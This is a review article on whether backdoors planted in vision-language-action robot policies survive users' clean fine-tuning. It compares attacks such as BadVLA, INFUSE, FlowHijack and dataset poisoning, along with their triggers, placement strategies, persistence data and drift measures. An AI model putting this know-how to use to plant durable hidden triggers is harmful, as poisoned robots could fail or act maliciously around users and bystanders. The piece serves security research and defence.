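# Do backdoors in generalist robot policies survive fine-tuning?

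## Shared robot policies, fine-tuning and backdoors

A generalist robot policy is a single model, trained on many robots and tasks, that turns observations and instructions into robot actions. Most current ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by further training a model pretrained on images and text to output robot actions. That training is expensive, so most users download someone else's weights (the base checkpoint) and fine-tune them on a modest set of demonstrations from their own robot.

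This habit creates a security problem because someone who controlled the checkpoint before its release could have hidden a backdoor in it. A backdoor is behaviour stored in the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular object, comes into view. The user's own training might remove the backdoor by accident, but researchers disagree about how likely that is. *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack on VLAs, reported a backdoor that kept working after further fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed most of that same backdoor's effect, and proposed INFUSE, a method for making backdoors last.

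### One checkpoint, from pretraining to the robot

OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, is a typical example. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), its developers started from Prismatic, a model that answers questions about images, and trained it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets covering many laboratories and robot types. Training took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs. The developers then put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, together with code for fine-tuning them.

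A user whose robot closely resembles one in the training data may be able to run the checkpoint as it is, but most users need to fine-tune it first. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, observe that VLAs struggle with new robot setups and need fine-tuning to perform well. A setup can be new in the robot's embodiment (its physical form, sensors and action space) or in its tasks and surroundings. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. The OpenVLA developers adapted their model to a Franka arm, a common research robot, with 10 to 150 demonstrations of each target task. After fine-tuning, the user points a camera at the workspace and types an instruction, and the model outputs a movement several times a second.

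Robot pretraining and downstream fine-tuning both rely on imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task, and the recording pairs each moment's camera image and instruction, and often the joint positions, with the action the person chose. Training adjusts the weights to make those recorded actions more probable. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, write the objective as

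$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,o,\ell)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction, $a$ the demonstrated action (or a short run of actions), $D$ the set of demonstrations, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$.

The average is taken only over the demonstrations in $D$. Clean data, meaning demonstrations without planted trigger-action pairs, will normally contain no example of the correct action with the trigger in view. Fine-tuning on such data therefore never directly teaches the model to ignore the trigger. It can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights the backdoor depends on. But if the trigger is an ordinary mug and a similar mug appears in the user's own recordings, those recordings do pair the trigger with correct actions.

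### The parts of a VLA

OpenVLA has three main components. A vision encoder of about 600 million parameters converts each patch of the camera image into a list of numbers. A projector, a small two-layer network, translates those lists into the format the language model takes as input. The language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, processes the translated image together with the written instruction. The pretrained vision and language layers make up the backbone, which holds most of a VLA's parameters.

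The original OpenVLA produces actions the way a language model produces words, one token at a time. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The developers divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary, so the model needs no separate output network. It takes no information about the robot's joints as input.

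Many later versions have both. Kim and colleagues built a variant, OpenVLA-OFT, with a small extra network that maps joint angles and gripper state into the language model's input. They also added an action head, the part of a VLA that turns the backbone's output into robot commands. Theirs outputs continuous values for several timesteps at once. With all the changes, average success on a standard simulated benchmark rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The original OpenVLA checkpoint contains neither of the added networks, so a user who starts from it has to train both from scratch, and an upstream attacker cannot have hidden anything in them.

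π0.5 has a different layout. Its backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, and its action head is a second, smaller network of 300 million parameters that Black and colleagues call the action expert. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of 50 movements. Joint positions enter the model as text tokens, alongside the instruction, so π0.5 has no separate input layer for them. A finding about how much that layer changes in OpenVLA-OFT consequently has no direct counterpart in π0.5.

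The proportions are typical of the field. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which presents an open robot arm and an accompanying VLA, describes most VLA backbones as having 2 to 4 billion parameters, with extremes of 500 million and 7 billion.

### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Freezing holds chosen modules fixed and updates the rest. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves all the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices beside them. If $W$ is one of the model's original weight matrices, the adapted layer uses

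$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$, and training changes only these two.

The OpenVLA developers compared several options on a Franka arm, using a slightly smaller version of their model and 33 trials per method.

| Method | Weights that training changes | Parameters trained | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All | 7,188 million | 69.7% |
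| LoRA (rank 32) | Added matrices only | 98 million | 68.2% |
| Sandwich | Vision encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 914 million | 62.1% |
| Frozen vision | All except the vision encoder | 6,760 million | 47.0% |
| Last layer only | Last layer and token embeddings | 465 million | 30.3% |

The standard errors are six to eight points, so chance could easily explain the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA fits on a single GPU, which makes it the natural choice for a small laboratory. The drop from freezing the vision encoder is harder to explain by chance, and the developers concluded that the visual features need to adapt to the new scene.

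A frozen module keeps exactly the weights the attacker released. LoRA also leaves the downloaded matrices unchanged, but this does not guarantee that a backdoor survives, because the robot runs on the sum $W + BA$, which can behave quite differently from $W$ alone. Full fine-tuning can change any weight, though it may change some parts of the model only slightly. The amount by which a module's weights change during fine-tuning is called its parameter drift, and much of the dispute over whether backdoors persist is about where drift is large or small.

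### Who plants the backdoor, and when

In one INFUSE demonstration, a robot arm told to knock over a plastic bottle did so on an ordinary table but failed when the trigger, a blue mug, was in the scene. A backdoor is untargeted if it merely makes the robot fail, and targeted if it makes the robot perform a particular action the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, noted that earlier published backdoors mostly caused task failure or made the robot hold still. BadVLA is explicitly untargeted. INFUSE trains the model towards specific malicious actions, but its main figures count failed tasks.

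The INFUSE paper describes the threat model that applies to a downloaded checkpoint. The attacker fully controls the base model's weights until release, but afterwards cannot access the user's demonstrations, influence the user's training or modify the model again. Such an attacker might be a dishonest publisher or someone who uploads a tampered copy of a well-known model. The user is unlikely to notice the tampering through ordinary use. *TrustVLA* (2026), a paper on defences, points out that users get VLAs through pipelines they cannot audit, and that a poisoned model can behave normally until the trigger appears.

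A weaker attacker could reach the same position through the training data. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, note that in open-source robotics, volunteers contribute recordings to shared datasets that developers use to train base models. There is no guarantee that every contributor is well-intentioned. Someone who adds poisoned recordings to such a dataset could affect a checkpoint before release without touching its weights.

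Much of the published work on VLA backdoors assumes an attacker with a hand in the last stage of training, which is a considerably easier position:

- *BadVLA* has in mind users who pay an outside company to train their model. That company can add training samples, change the training objective and steer the optimisation, although it cannot change the architecture or the deployment.
- Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, let the attacker poison the dataset on which the user fine-tunes, without any knowledge of the model. Their trigger is the robot arm's starting pose, and they report attack success above 90%.
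- *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) likewise has the attacker alter some of the demonstrations before the user fine-tunes on them.

Bühler and Schutera fine-tuned smolVLA, a small open VLA, to pick up a Lego brick, first on clean recordings and then on a mixture that included a few poisoned ones. With three poisoned recordings among 320 clean ones, the robot never completed the task when the instruction contained a trigger word, and success stayed at about 50% when it didn't. They tested the robot straight after the poisoned training, with no clean fine-tuning in between, so the result shows how easily a backdoor can be inserted but not how long it lasts. They also leave open whether so few recordings would be enough in a much larger dataset, which an attack on a base checkpoint through community data would require.

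The INFUSE paper sets out three conditions for an attacker who loses all access at release. Here $f_0$ is the clean base model, $f_\dagger$ is the poisoned model, and $f_u$ is the user's model after fine-tuning $f_\dagger$ on clean data.

1. **Normal behaviour without the trigger.** For any clean input $x$, $f_\dagger(x) \approx f_0(x)$. Otherwise the checkpoint would perform badly and people would stop using it.
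2. **Malicious behaviour with the trigger.** For any input $x'$ that contains the trigger, $f_\dagger(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen action.
3. **Persistence.** After the user's fine-tuning, $f_u(x') = y^*$ still holds, even though the user's data contain no poisoned examples.

An attacker who controls the final training run has to meet only the first two conditions. The third is difficult because the attacker must fix the weights without knowing which robot, tasks or fine-tuning method the user will choose. It also requires an exact match to $y^*$ on every triggered input, which is stricter than what the experiments check. Researchers treat persistence as a matter of degree and estimate it from how often the robot fails.

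### How the papers score a backdoor

Robots often fail without any help from an attacker, so a raw count of failures would exaggerate a backdoor's strength. *BadVLA* corrects for this with a formula for attack success rate (ASR) that INFUSE later adopted:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \left(1 - \frac{\text{triggered success of attacked model}}{\text{triggered success of clean model}}\right) \times \frac{\text{untriggered success of attacked model}}{\text{untriggered success of clean model}}\right)$$

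"Success" means the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, and papers multiply the result by 100 to give a percentage. The first factor is the fraction of normal performance lost when the trigger is present. Its denominator is a clean model's success with the same trigger object in view, because an unfamiliar mug on the table may disrupt even a clean model. The second factor compares the two models' clean success rates, meaning their success with no trigger present, and lowers the score if the attack has damaged ordinary performance. The cap at 1 applies when the attacked model does better than the clean one on untriggered trials.

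Suppose a clean model completes 50% of its tasks whether or not the trigger, a mug, is in view. The attacked model completes 40% without the mug and 10% with it. The first factor is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8 and the second is 40/50 = 0.8, so the ASR is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If the attacked model still completed 50% of its tasks without the mug, the ASR would be 80%. If it completed 50% with the mug in view, as the clean model does, the ASR would be zero.

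Researchers measure persistence by recalculating the ASR after clean fine-tuning. The ASR is a score calculated from four success rates, not the probability that the robot carries out the attacker's chosen action. This difference matters when comparing papers.

### LIBERO and SimplerEnv

Most of the published figures come from two simulated benchmarks. One, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), has 130 tabletop tasks, each with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: the layout of the scene (LIBERO-Spatial), the object to pick up (LIBERO-Object) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal). The other 100 tasks mix these differences and are split into 90 short tasks (LIBERO-90) and ten long ones (LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10). In its main LIBERO experiments, the INFUSE paper plants the backdoor using LIBERO-90, then fine-tunes on the four smaller suites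 as a user would, so the attacker and user share a simulator and a robot arm.

SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER, tests policies trained on real recordings in simulated versions of real robot setups. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) modelled two robots, the Google Robot and the smaller WidowX arm, and found that policies' scores in simulation correlated strongly with their scores on the physical robots. BadVLA's SimplerEnv results use Google Robot tasks such as picking up a Coke can, whereas INFUSE's use WidowX tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, so their results are not directly comparable. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robot policies, reports that the original WidowX tests have only 24 trials per task and repeats each trial five times because that number is small. With 24 trials, a single success or failure changes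 the success rate by about four percentage points.

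## The case that backdoors survive fine-tuning without special placement

The INFUSE attack relies on putting the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. Several other papers suggest that a backdoor will usually survive fine-tuning wherever it is in the model, because clean demonstrations never contain the trigger, so training on them never penalizes the triggered response.

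Suppose a user fine-tunes a poisoned checkpoint on 50 recordings of a robot arm stacking plates. Many settings of the weights, some with the backdoor and some without, would reproduce those recordings equally well and get the same score from the training objective. Training starts from a setting with the backdoor and changes the weights roughly as much as the recordings require. Unless those changes happen to disturb the weights that produce the triggered response, the backdoor will survive.

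Users also rely on fine-tuning to keep most of what the checkpoint has learned. A few dozen demonstrations can be enough to adapt OpenVLA because its general skill at recognising objects and moving an arm carries over. The backdoor is learned too, so training light enough to preserve these skills may also preserve the backdoor. An untargeted backdoor should be especially likely to survive because it only has to make the robot fail, and a task can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right.

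### Learning new tasks with the backdoor in place

*BadVLA* (preprint May 2025, NeurIPS 2025) fits this argument unusually well because its attack ends with a round of clean training.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker changes only the perception module, which turns camera images into features for the rest of the model. In the OpenVLA experiments, this meant changing the projector. The attacker trains the module to keep the features of ordinary images close to those from an untouched copy of the model, while pushing the features of triggered images far away. This training reduced the cosine similarity between the features of clean and triggered versions of an image from 0.98 to 0.21. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

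In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains everything else on clean demonstrations. The rest of the model learns to act on ordinary features but not on the displaced ones. When the trigger appears, the robot typically starts normally, then drifts off course and fails to grasp the object.

This design leaves later training little to correct. The robot fails because its later layers were never trained on the displaced features, and more clean training doesn't change that. The model has no stored malicious action for new demonstrations to overwrite. As long as the perception module keeps sending triggered images to the same remote region, the user's fine-tuning repeats the attacker's second stage. *BadVLA* also reports that a model that skipped the second stage completed no tasks, even without the trigger, so the attack needs clean training to be usable.

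The paper tests persistence on four models, each backdoored during training on one LIBERO suite. Before fine-tuning, none could complete any task from the other three suites. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on each of those suites. In the table, the first figure is the ASR on the new suite after fine-tuning, and the figure in brackets is the clean success rate.

| Suite used to plant the backdoor | Fine-tuned on LIBERO-10 | Fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal | Fine-tuned on LIBERO-Object | Fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial |
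|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | – | 71.2% (70.0%) | 100% (98.3%) | 91.3% (86.7%) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 86.0% (81.7%) | – | 98.4% (96.7%) | 100% (100%) |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% (93.3%) | 94.9% (93.3%) | – | 100% (95.0%) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 82.4% (78.3%) | 96.6% (95.0%) | 100% (100%) | – |

The twelve scores average 93%. (The paper's text gives 98.2% as the score for moving from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Object. In its table that figure belongs to the opposite move, and the score for LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Object is 100%.)

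Even the lowest score, 71.2%, is low only because the model learned the new tasks fairly poorly, not because the backdoor weakened. Without the trigger, this model completed 70.0% of LIBERO-Goal tasks, compared with 98.3% for a clean model, so the second factor in the ASR formula is 70.0/98.3, or 0.712. That equals the whole score, so the first factor must be 1, meaning the robot never completed a task with the trigger in view. The same arithmetic gives a triggered success rate of zero in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the formula's cap at 1 could hide a rate of up to about 5%. All the success rates are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 trials per suite, so the true rate could be a few per cent even where the measured rate is zero.

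This is the strongest result for the view. Fine-tuning raised the models' success rates on the new suites from zero to between 70% and 100%, but the trigger still stopped the robot almost every time. The researchers conclude that the backdoor lies in deep feature representations that new training doesn't overwrite.

The BadVLA paper does not measure which weights changed or specify which modules were trained in the further fine-tuning. If the perception module stayed frozen, as in the attack's second stage, the part holding the backdoor could not have changed, and the test would reveal little about whether the backdoor survives when a user trains the whole model. When Zhou and colleagues, who developed INFUSE, fine-tuned BadVLA models on clean LIBERO data, the attack success rate averaged only 31.7%. The starting point also matters, because the BadVLA models were versions of OpenVLA already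 specialised to one LIBERO suite, whereas a typical user downloads a general base checkpoint.

### Thousands of further training steps

A single measurement after fine-tuning can't show whether a backdoor is stable or fading. Two 2026 papers report measurements at several points during clean training, for quite different attacks.

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Like its successor, π0 produces movements by gradually refining random noise, a technique called flow matching. The model outputs a direction in which to adjust the draft action, and the robot's software follows these directions from noise to a finished movement:

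$$\frac{dA_\tau}{d\tau} = v_\theta(A_\tau, o, \tau), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Here $A_0$ is pure noise, $A_1$ is the finished action, $o$ is the observation (including the instruction), and $v_\theta$ is the direction the model outputs at stage $\tau$. When the trigger is in view, the attack changes the directions in the early stages, and the error carries through to the finished action. The attacker tampers with an open model and then publishes it as an improved version.

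An and colleagues planted the backdoor with LoRA matrices in both the backbone and the action head, without trying to find stable parts of the model. They then trained the poisoned model further on clean data, again with LoRA, and retested it at four points. They define ASR as the share of tasks that fail when the trigger is present, which is a simpler measure than BadVLA's.

| Clean training steps | LIBERO-Goal: ASR | LIBERO-Goal: clean success | LIBERO-Spatial: ASR | LIBERO-Spatial: clean success |
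|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.0% | 73.3% | 95.8% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 94.3% | 72.8% | 95.6% |
| 3,000 | 86.7% | 94.3% | 64.7% | 95.8% |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 94.5% | 58.2% | 96.2% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 94.7% | 55.6% | 96.1% |

Ordinary failures inflate these scores a little. BadVLA's formula would lower the final scores by about two points, assuming the trigger doesn't disturb a clean model. The starting scores match those of the attack version that uses an object's state, such as an upside-down cup, as the trigger and drives the robot to a fixed pose. A second version, which makes the robot narrowly miss its target, was stronger on LIBERO-Spatial, at 91.1%, but the paper gives no fine-tuning curve for it.

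After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, two-thirds of triggered LIBERO-Goal tasks and more than half of triggered LIBERO-Spatial tasks still failed, which is enough to make the robot dangerous. But the backdoor was weaker than the one the attacker released, by 32 points on one suite and 18 on the other. Most of the loss came between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and the last 5,000 steps removed only two or three points.

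The flattening curve may be a sign of robustness, as An and colleagues believe, or the later steps of clean training may hardly have changed the model. The model could already do about 95% of the tasks before that training began and improved by less than one point on either suite, so it had little left to learn. The BadVLA test was more demanding in that respect, because its models had to learn tasks they could not do.

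The researchers hypothesise that the backdoor survives because it occupies "low-rank subspaces" of the weights that clean fine-tuning does not significantly alter. A low-rank change affects a weight matrix along only a few of the thousands of available directions. If clean fine-tuning moves the weights along other directions, the two changes can coexist with little interference.

The researchers did not test this hypothesis. A test could measure the overlap between the directions that clean training changes and those that carry the backdoor, or remove the backdoor directions and check whether the triggered behaviour disappears. The backdoor is low-rank almost by construction, since the researchers planted it with LoRA, which can only make low-rank changes. It is still unclear whether clean training leaves those directions alone, but the backdoor lost up to a third of its effect, which suggests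 that it does so only in part.

The erosion needs explaining too, because the clean data never included the trigger. When An and colleagues trained on the attack objectives alone, without the part that rewards normal behaviour, clean success fell to 0% on all four suites, even though no training example paired an ordinary scene with a wrong action. The malicious response evidently spread from triggered scenes to ordinary ones, which look almost the same. Clean fine-tuning could plausibly cause the reverse, with correct actions learned in ordinary scenes spreading to triggered ones. This effect would be slower, because a model that already succeeds 95% of the time makes few errors to learn from.

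If so, a backdoor should last longer when the model represents triggered and ordinary scenes very differently, which is what BadVLA aims for. BadVLA may not achieve that separation for every trigger. When An and colleagues adapted it to π0, a conspicuous white block gave ASRs of 95% to 100%, but subtle changes to an object's state gave only 11.2% on LIBERO-Goal and 13.4% on LIBERO-Spatial. They suspect that the backbone has learned to treat such small variations as equivalent, which makes it hard to train it to separate them.

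In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor with a harder goal than making the robot fail. When the trigger is in view, the robot ignores its instruction and carries out a different task from start to finish, such as picking up a cup and setting it down on a plate. They count a trial as a success for the attacker only if the object ends up resting stably in the right place. A clumsy robot that drops things would therefore score badly on this measure, though it would score well on FlowHijack's.

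Researchers planted a backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT by including five poisoned demonstrations in a set of 500, then trained the model further on clean data only. Each measurement used 500 triggered and 500 clean episodes on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Clean training steps | Attacker's task completed (trigger present) | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| 5,000 | 73.4% | 90.2% |

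The backdoor kept 85% of its original strength. This is striking because the behaviour is long and coordinated, and an error in the approach, grasp, transport or placement would spoil it. With 500 episodes, the standard error of each figure is about two points or less, so chance probably doesn't explain the first drop (nine points), but it could explain the second (four points).

Clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, and Huang and colleagues think a general loss of skill explains part of the backdoor's decline. The timing supports this only for the later steps. In the first 1,000 steps, the attacker's success fell by nine points while clean success barely moved, so something specific to the backdoor must have weakened. Over the next 4,000, both fell by about the same amount, so a general loss of skill could explain the whole change. Oddly, more training on clean data made the robot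 worse at its normal work, and a user who noticed would probably go back to an earlier version.

The figures may also understate the remaining danger. Before clean training, the trigger made the robot fail its instructed task in 96.2% of trials, about ten percentage points more often than it made the robot complete the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the robot failed its instructed task after clean training. The trigger may still have caused that failure in some trials where the robot no longer completed the attacker's task.

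The paper gives two reasons for the persistence. The trigger is a whole object, which the model can recognise under varied conditions, and the attack merges its changes into the model's ordinary weights. Merging explains why a user can't remove the backdoor by deleting a separate LoRA file, but it is less clear why it would stop further training from altering the merged weights. The paper doesn't compare merged and unmerged versions after clean training or run the same test on rival attacks, so it can't show that either feature is responsible. The persistence test also covers only one model on one suite.

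### A watermark designed to outlast fine-tuning

Some developers want a hidden behaviour to survive fine-tuning so that they can check whether someone else's policy derives from theirs. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, GuardVLA, in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The developer trains the model on images that carry a faint hidden pattern, and this training leaves a trace in the weights that serves as a watermark. To check a suspect model, an auditor temporarily replaces its projector and action head with a specially trained projector and a classifier that outputs the probability that the model carries the watermark. These replacement parts are absent during normal use, and the robot behaves as usual.

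Before further training, the average probability was at least 99.7% for watermarked versions of three VLAs, and at most 0.6% for clean models and for models trained with other hidden patterns. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned watermarked models in several ways, two of which could be expected to weaken the watermark.

| Further training | Task success afterwards | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
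| From LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Spatial | About 99% | Close to 100% throughout |
| On LIBERO-10 with one camera view instead of two | 85–87% | Close to 100% throughout |
| Distillation: training a copy to imitate the watermarked model | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Training that tries to suppress the detector's response | 86.6% | 100.0% |

In a separate comparison with other ownership tests, the figure after fine-tuning is 99.96%. The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. In the distillation test, the copy started from the watermarked weights and trained for only 400 steps. In the suppression test, the training objective gave watermark removal one-hundredth the weight of task performance. The first two rows are more relevant to persistence because they describe ordinary adaptation. The change of camera views is a useful addition because none of the three attack papers altered the robot's inputs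 in this way.

Sun and colleagues also give the closest thing in these papers to a formal argument for persistence. Each step of ordinary gradient descent moves the weights by the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. If no gradient is larger than $G$ and the learning rates add up to at most $S$, the total movement has a limit:

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_w \rVert \le G S$$

Here $\theta_w$ is the released set of weights and $\theta_T$ is the set after $T$ steps. Suppose the detector's raw score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of movement in the weights, and watermarked models outscore unmarked ones by at least $\Delta$ on average. The watermark then remains detectable if

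$$L G S < \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

The same reasoning would apply to a harmful backdoor, with a measure of the triggered response in place of the detector's score. It formalises the idea that a small enough change to the model can't undo a strong enough response. The result proves that some amount of fine-tuning is harmless to the watermark, but not that a typical user's fine-tuning falls below that amount. Sun and colleagues do not estimate $L$, $G$, $S$ or $\Delta$ for any actual VLA, and in a network with billions of weights $L$ could be so large that the guarantee covers only minute changes.

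GuardVLA's scores also measure detection by a trained classifier, which is easier to achieve than an attack. The classifier can pick up a trace far too faint to move a robot arm, whereas a backdoor has to work through the model's own action head. Sun and colleagues built a version in which the watermark produces a distinctive arm movement, again with replacement parts fitted, but their fine-tuning figures all come from the classifier. Near-perfect detection is therefore good evidence that traces of earlier training survive fine-tuning in the weights, but weaker evidence that a triggered behaviour would still work.

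### Closely related tasks and saturated scores

All four papers test persistence by fine-tuning on data similar to the data used to plant the backdoor or watermark. BadVLA only moves its models from one LIBERO suite to another. FlowHijack and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* continue training on clean data from the same benchmark, for tasks the model can already do. GuardVLA either changes suite or removes a camera view. An et al. and Huang et al. demonstrated their attacks on physical arms, but without clean fine-tuning after planting the backdoor. These experiments in effect simulate a user who downloads a policy already tuned to LIBERO and trains it on more LIBERO data. A user with a different arm, new cameras and unfamiliar tasks would probably have to change the model much more.

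The results also differ by whether the measure could show a small weakening of the backdoor. The two papers that tracked a behaviour over time found that it lost between 15% and 32% of its starting strength. BadVLA and GuardVLA found almost no loss, but their measures were at or near their limits. A robot that fails every triggered task will keep failing them all until its backdoor has weakened enough for it to complete some. FlowHijack's results on LIBERO-Goal fit this pattern. The ASR was still 100% after 1,000 clean steps, then fell by 30 points over the next 4,000.

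## The case that fine-tuning erases most backdoors, except those in parts it barely changes

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced INFUSE in January 2026, argue instead that clean fine-tuning removes most of an ordinary backdoor because it changes weights the backdoor relies on. They also argue that it leaves large parts of a VLA almost unchanged, so a backdoor confined to those parts should last.

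### What clean fine-tuning left of earlier attacks

The main experiment uses OpenVLA-7B, with LIBERO-90 for planting the backdoor and the four smaller LIBERO suites for clean fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues compared INFUSE with three other attacks, and report these average ASRs after the user's training:

- 7.8% for an attack in the style of BadNets, an early backdoor method for image classifiers, which pairs a fixed patch in the camera image with a malicious action.
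- 27.4% for an adversarial attack, which trains the model to answer the trigger with an action as far as possible from the correct one.
- 31.7% for BadVLA, whose own persistence tests gave an average of 93%.

A low score after fine-tuning is evidence of erasure only if the backdoor worked beforehand, which is doubtful for the BadNets-style attack. Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) tried BadNets on OpenVLA, with no clean fine-tuning afterwards, in *ATAAT*, a paper on planting backdoors in VLAs. The trigger produced the attacker's behaviour in at most 6.4% of trials, and the poisoned models also failed more than 90% of their ordinary tasks. The 7.8% could therefore reflect a backdoor that never worked.

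BadVLA is a better test because its backdoor is strong before fine-tuning. When *TrustVLA* reproduced the attack with no separate round of user fine-tuning afterward, OpenVLA failed all 2,000 triggered trials (500 on each suite). If the backdoored model that Zhou and colleagues used started near that failure rate, clean fine-tuning removed about two-thirds of the backdoor's effect.

They also ran the comparison on π0.5, where BadVLA held up better. The table gives success rates after clean fine-tuning.

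| Suite | Clean model, no trigger | BadVLA model, no trigger | BadVLA model, trigger present | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8% | 91.6% | 56.2% | 39.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 29.1% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 72.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.0% | 82.0% | 50.8% | 39.7% |

The average is 45.2%, but the LIBERO-Goal score is much higher than the others. With the trigger in view, the robot still failed four out of five tasks on that suite. The lowest score on π0.5 for INFUSE, the durable attack, was 73.5%, on LIBERO-Spatial, so the supposedly fragile attack did about as well on its best suite as INFUSE did on its worst. Zhou and colleagues write that fine-tuning "easily" erases earlier backdoors, but their figures support the weaker claim that it usually removes more than half of the effect, and what remains can still be dangerous.

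### How training without the trigger can weaken it

FlowHijack's decline suggested that a policy that learns correct actions in ordinary scenes can also start taking them in scenes with the trigger. Chen and colleagues measured a conflict between ordinary and backdoor training that could explain how this happens.

They tracked this conflict while training OpenVLA on ordinary and poisoned examples together. At each stage they computed the gradients for the ordinary tasks and for the backdoor, and took the cosine similarity between them. For a version of BadVLA adapted to an attacker with less control, the similarity settled at about −0.4, so the two gradients pushed the weights in partly opposite directions.

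The consequence for a later user follows from a short calculation. Let $L_c$ be the model's error on clean data and $L_b$ its error on the backdoor task, which is low when the backdoor works. A small step of clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_c$. To a first approximation, it changes the backdoor error by

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c = -\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_b\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_c\rVert\cos\varphi$$

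where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is negative, $\Delta L_b$ is positive and the backdoor gets worse at its job. If the cosine is zero, the step leaves the backdoor alone.

The effect also grows with the size of $\nabla L_c$, so fine-tuning should erode the backdoor faster when the model has more to learn. That fits FlowHijack's slow late decline, but not BadVLA's own tests, in which the trigger kept working after models learned whole new suites.

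This extrapolates from what Chen and colleagues measured. They recorded the gradients during joint training on both tasks, and nobody has shown that the conflict stays at −0.4 when training continues on clean data alone.

### Three ways to measure drift

If erosion comes from changes to the weights, an attacker would want to know where those changes are smallest. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on several clean environments and compared each module before and after, using three measures of drift. Leaving aside details of normalisation, the simplest is the mean absolute change in a module's weights:

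$$D_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert\theta_i'-\theta_i\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights in the module, and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ are the values of the $i$-th weight before and after fine-tuning. The measure's main weakness is that it treats every weight as equally important. Some weights can change a lot without affecting the robot's actions, while small changes to others affect them greatly.

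A second measure corrects for this by weighting each change by its Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's output depends on that weight:

$$D_{\text{F}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,(\theta_i'-\theta_i)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 1 and moves by 0.01, while another has a Fisher value of 0.001 and moves by 0.1. The second moved ten times as far. But multiplying each squared change by its Fisher value gives 0.0001 for the first and 0.00001 for the second, so the first weight's change is ten times as large by this measure.

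The remaining measure looks at what a module computes. If $h(x;\theta)$ is the list of numbers (the activations) that a module outputs for input $x$, a simple version of the shift is

$$D_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h(x;\theta')-h(x;\theta)\rVert$$

Activations can shift even when a module's own weights stay fixed, because earlier modules now send it different inputs. Many tiny weight changes can also add up to a large shift if they all push the same way. A backdoor depends on the signals that reach it as well as on the weights that store it, so this measure catches a kind of damage that the weight measures miss. (A raw distance also counts harmless rotations of the activations as a shift. Researchers often use similarity scores that ignore them.)

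Zhou and colleagues say on their project page that fine-tuning changed the action head and the joint-position layer, a small network that feeds joint angles into the language model, 100 to 1,000 times more than it changed the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. By these measures, nearly all of the model is stable, and the parts that change most are small and closest to the robot.

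That ratio compares typical changes per weight, but the backbone has vastly more weights. If one module has 100 times as many weights as another and each weight changes by a hundredth as much, the total change is the same. A small relative change in the backbone could still disturb a backdoor.

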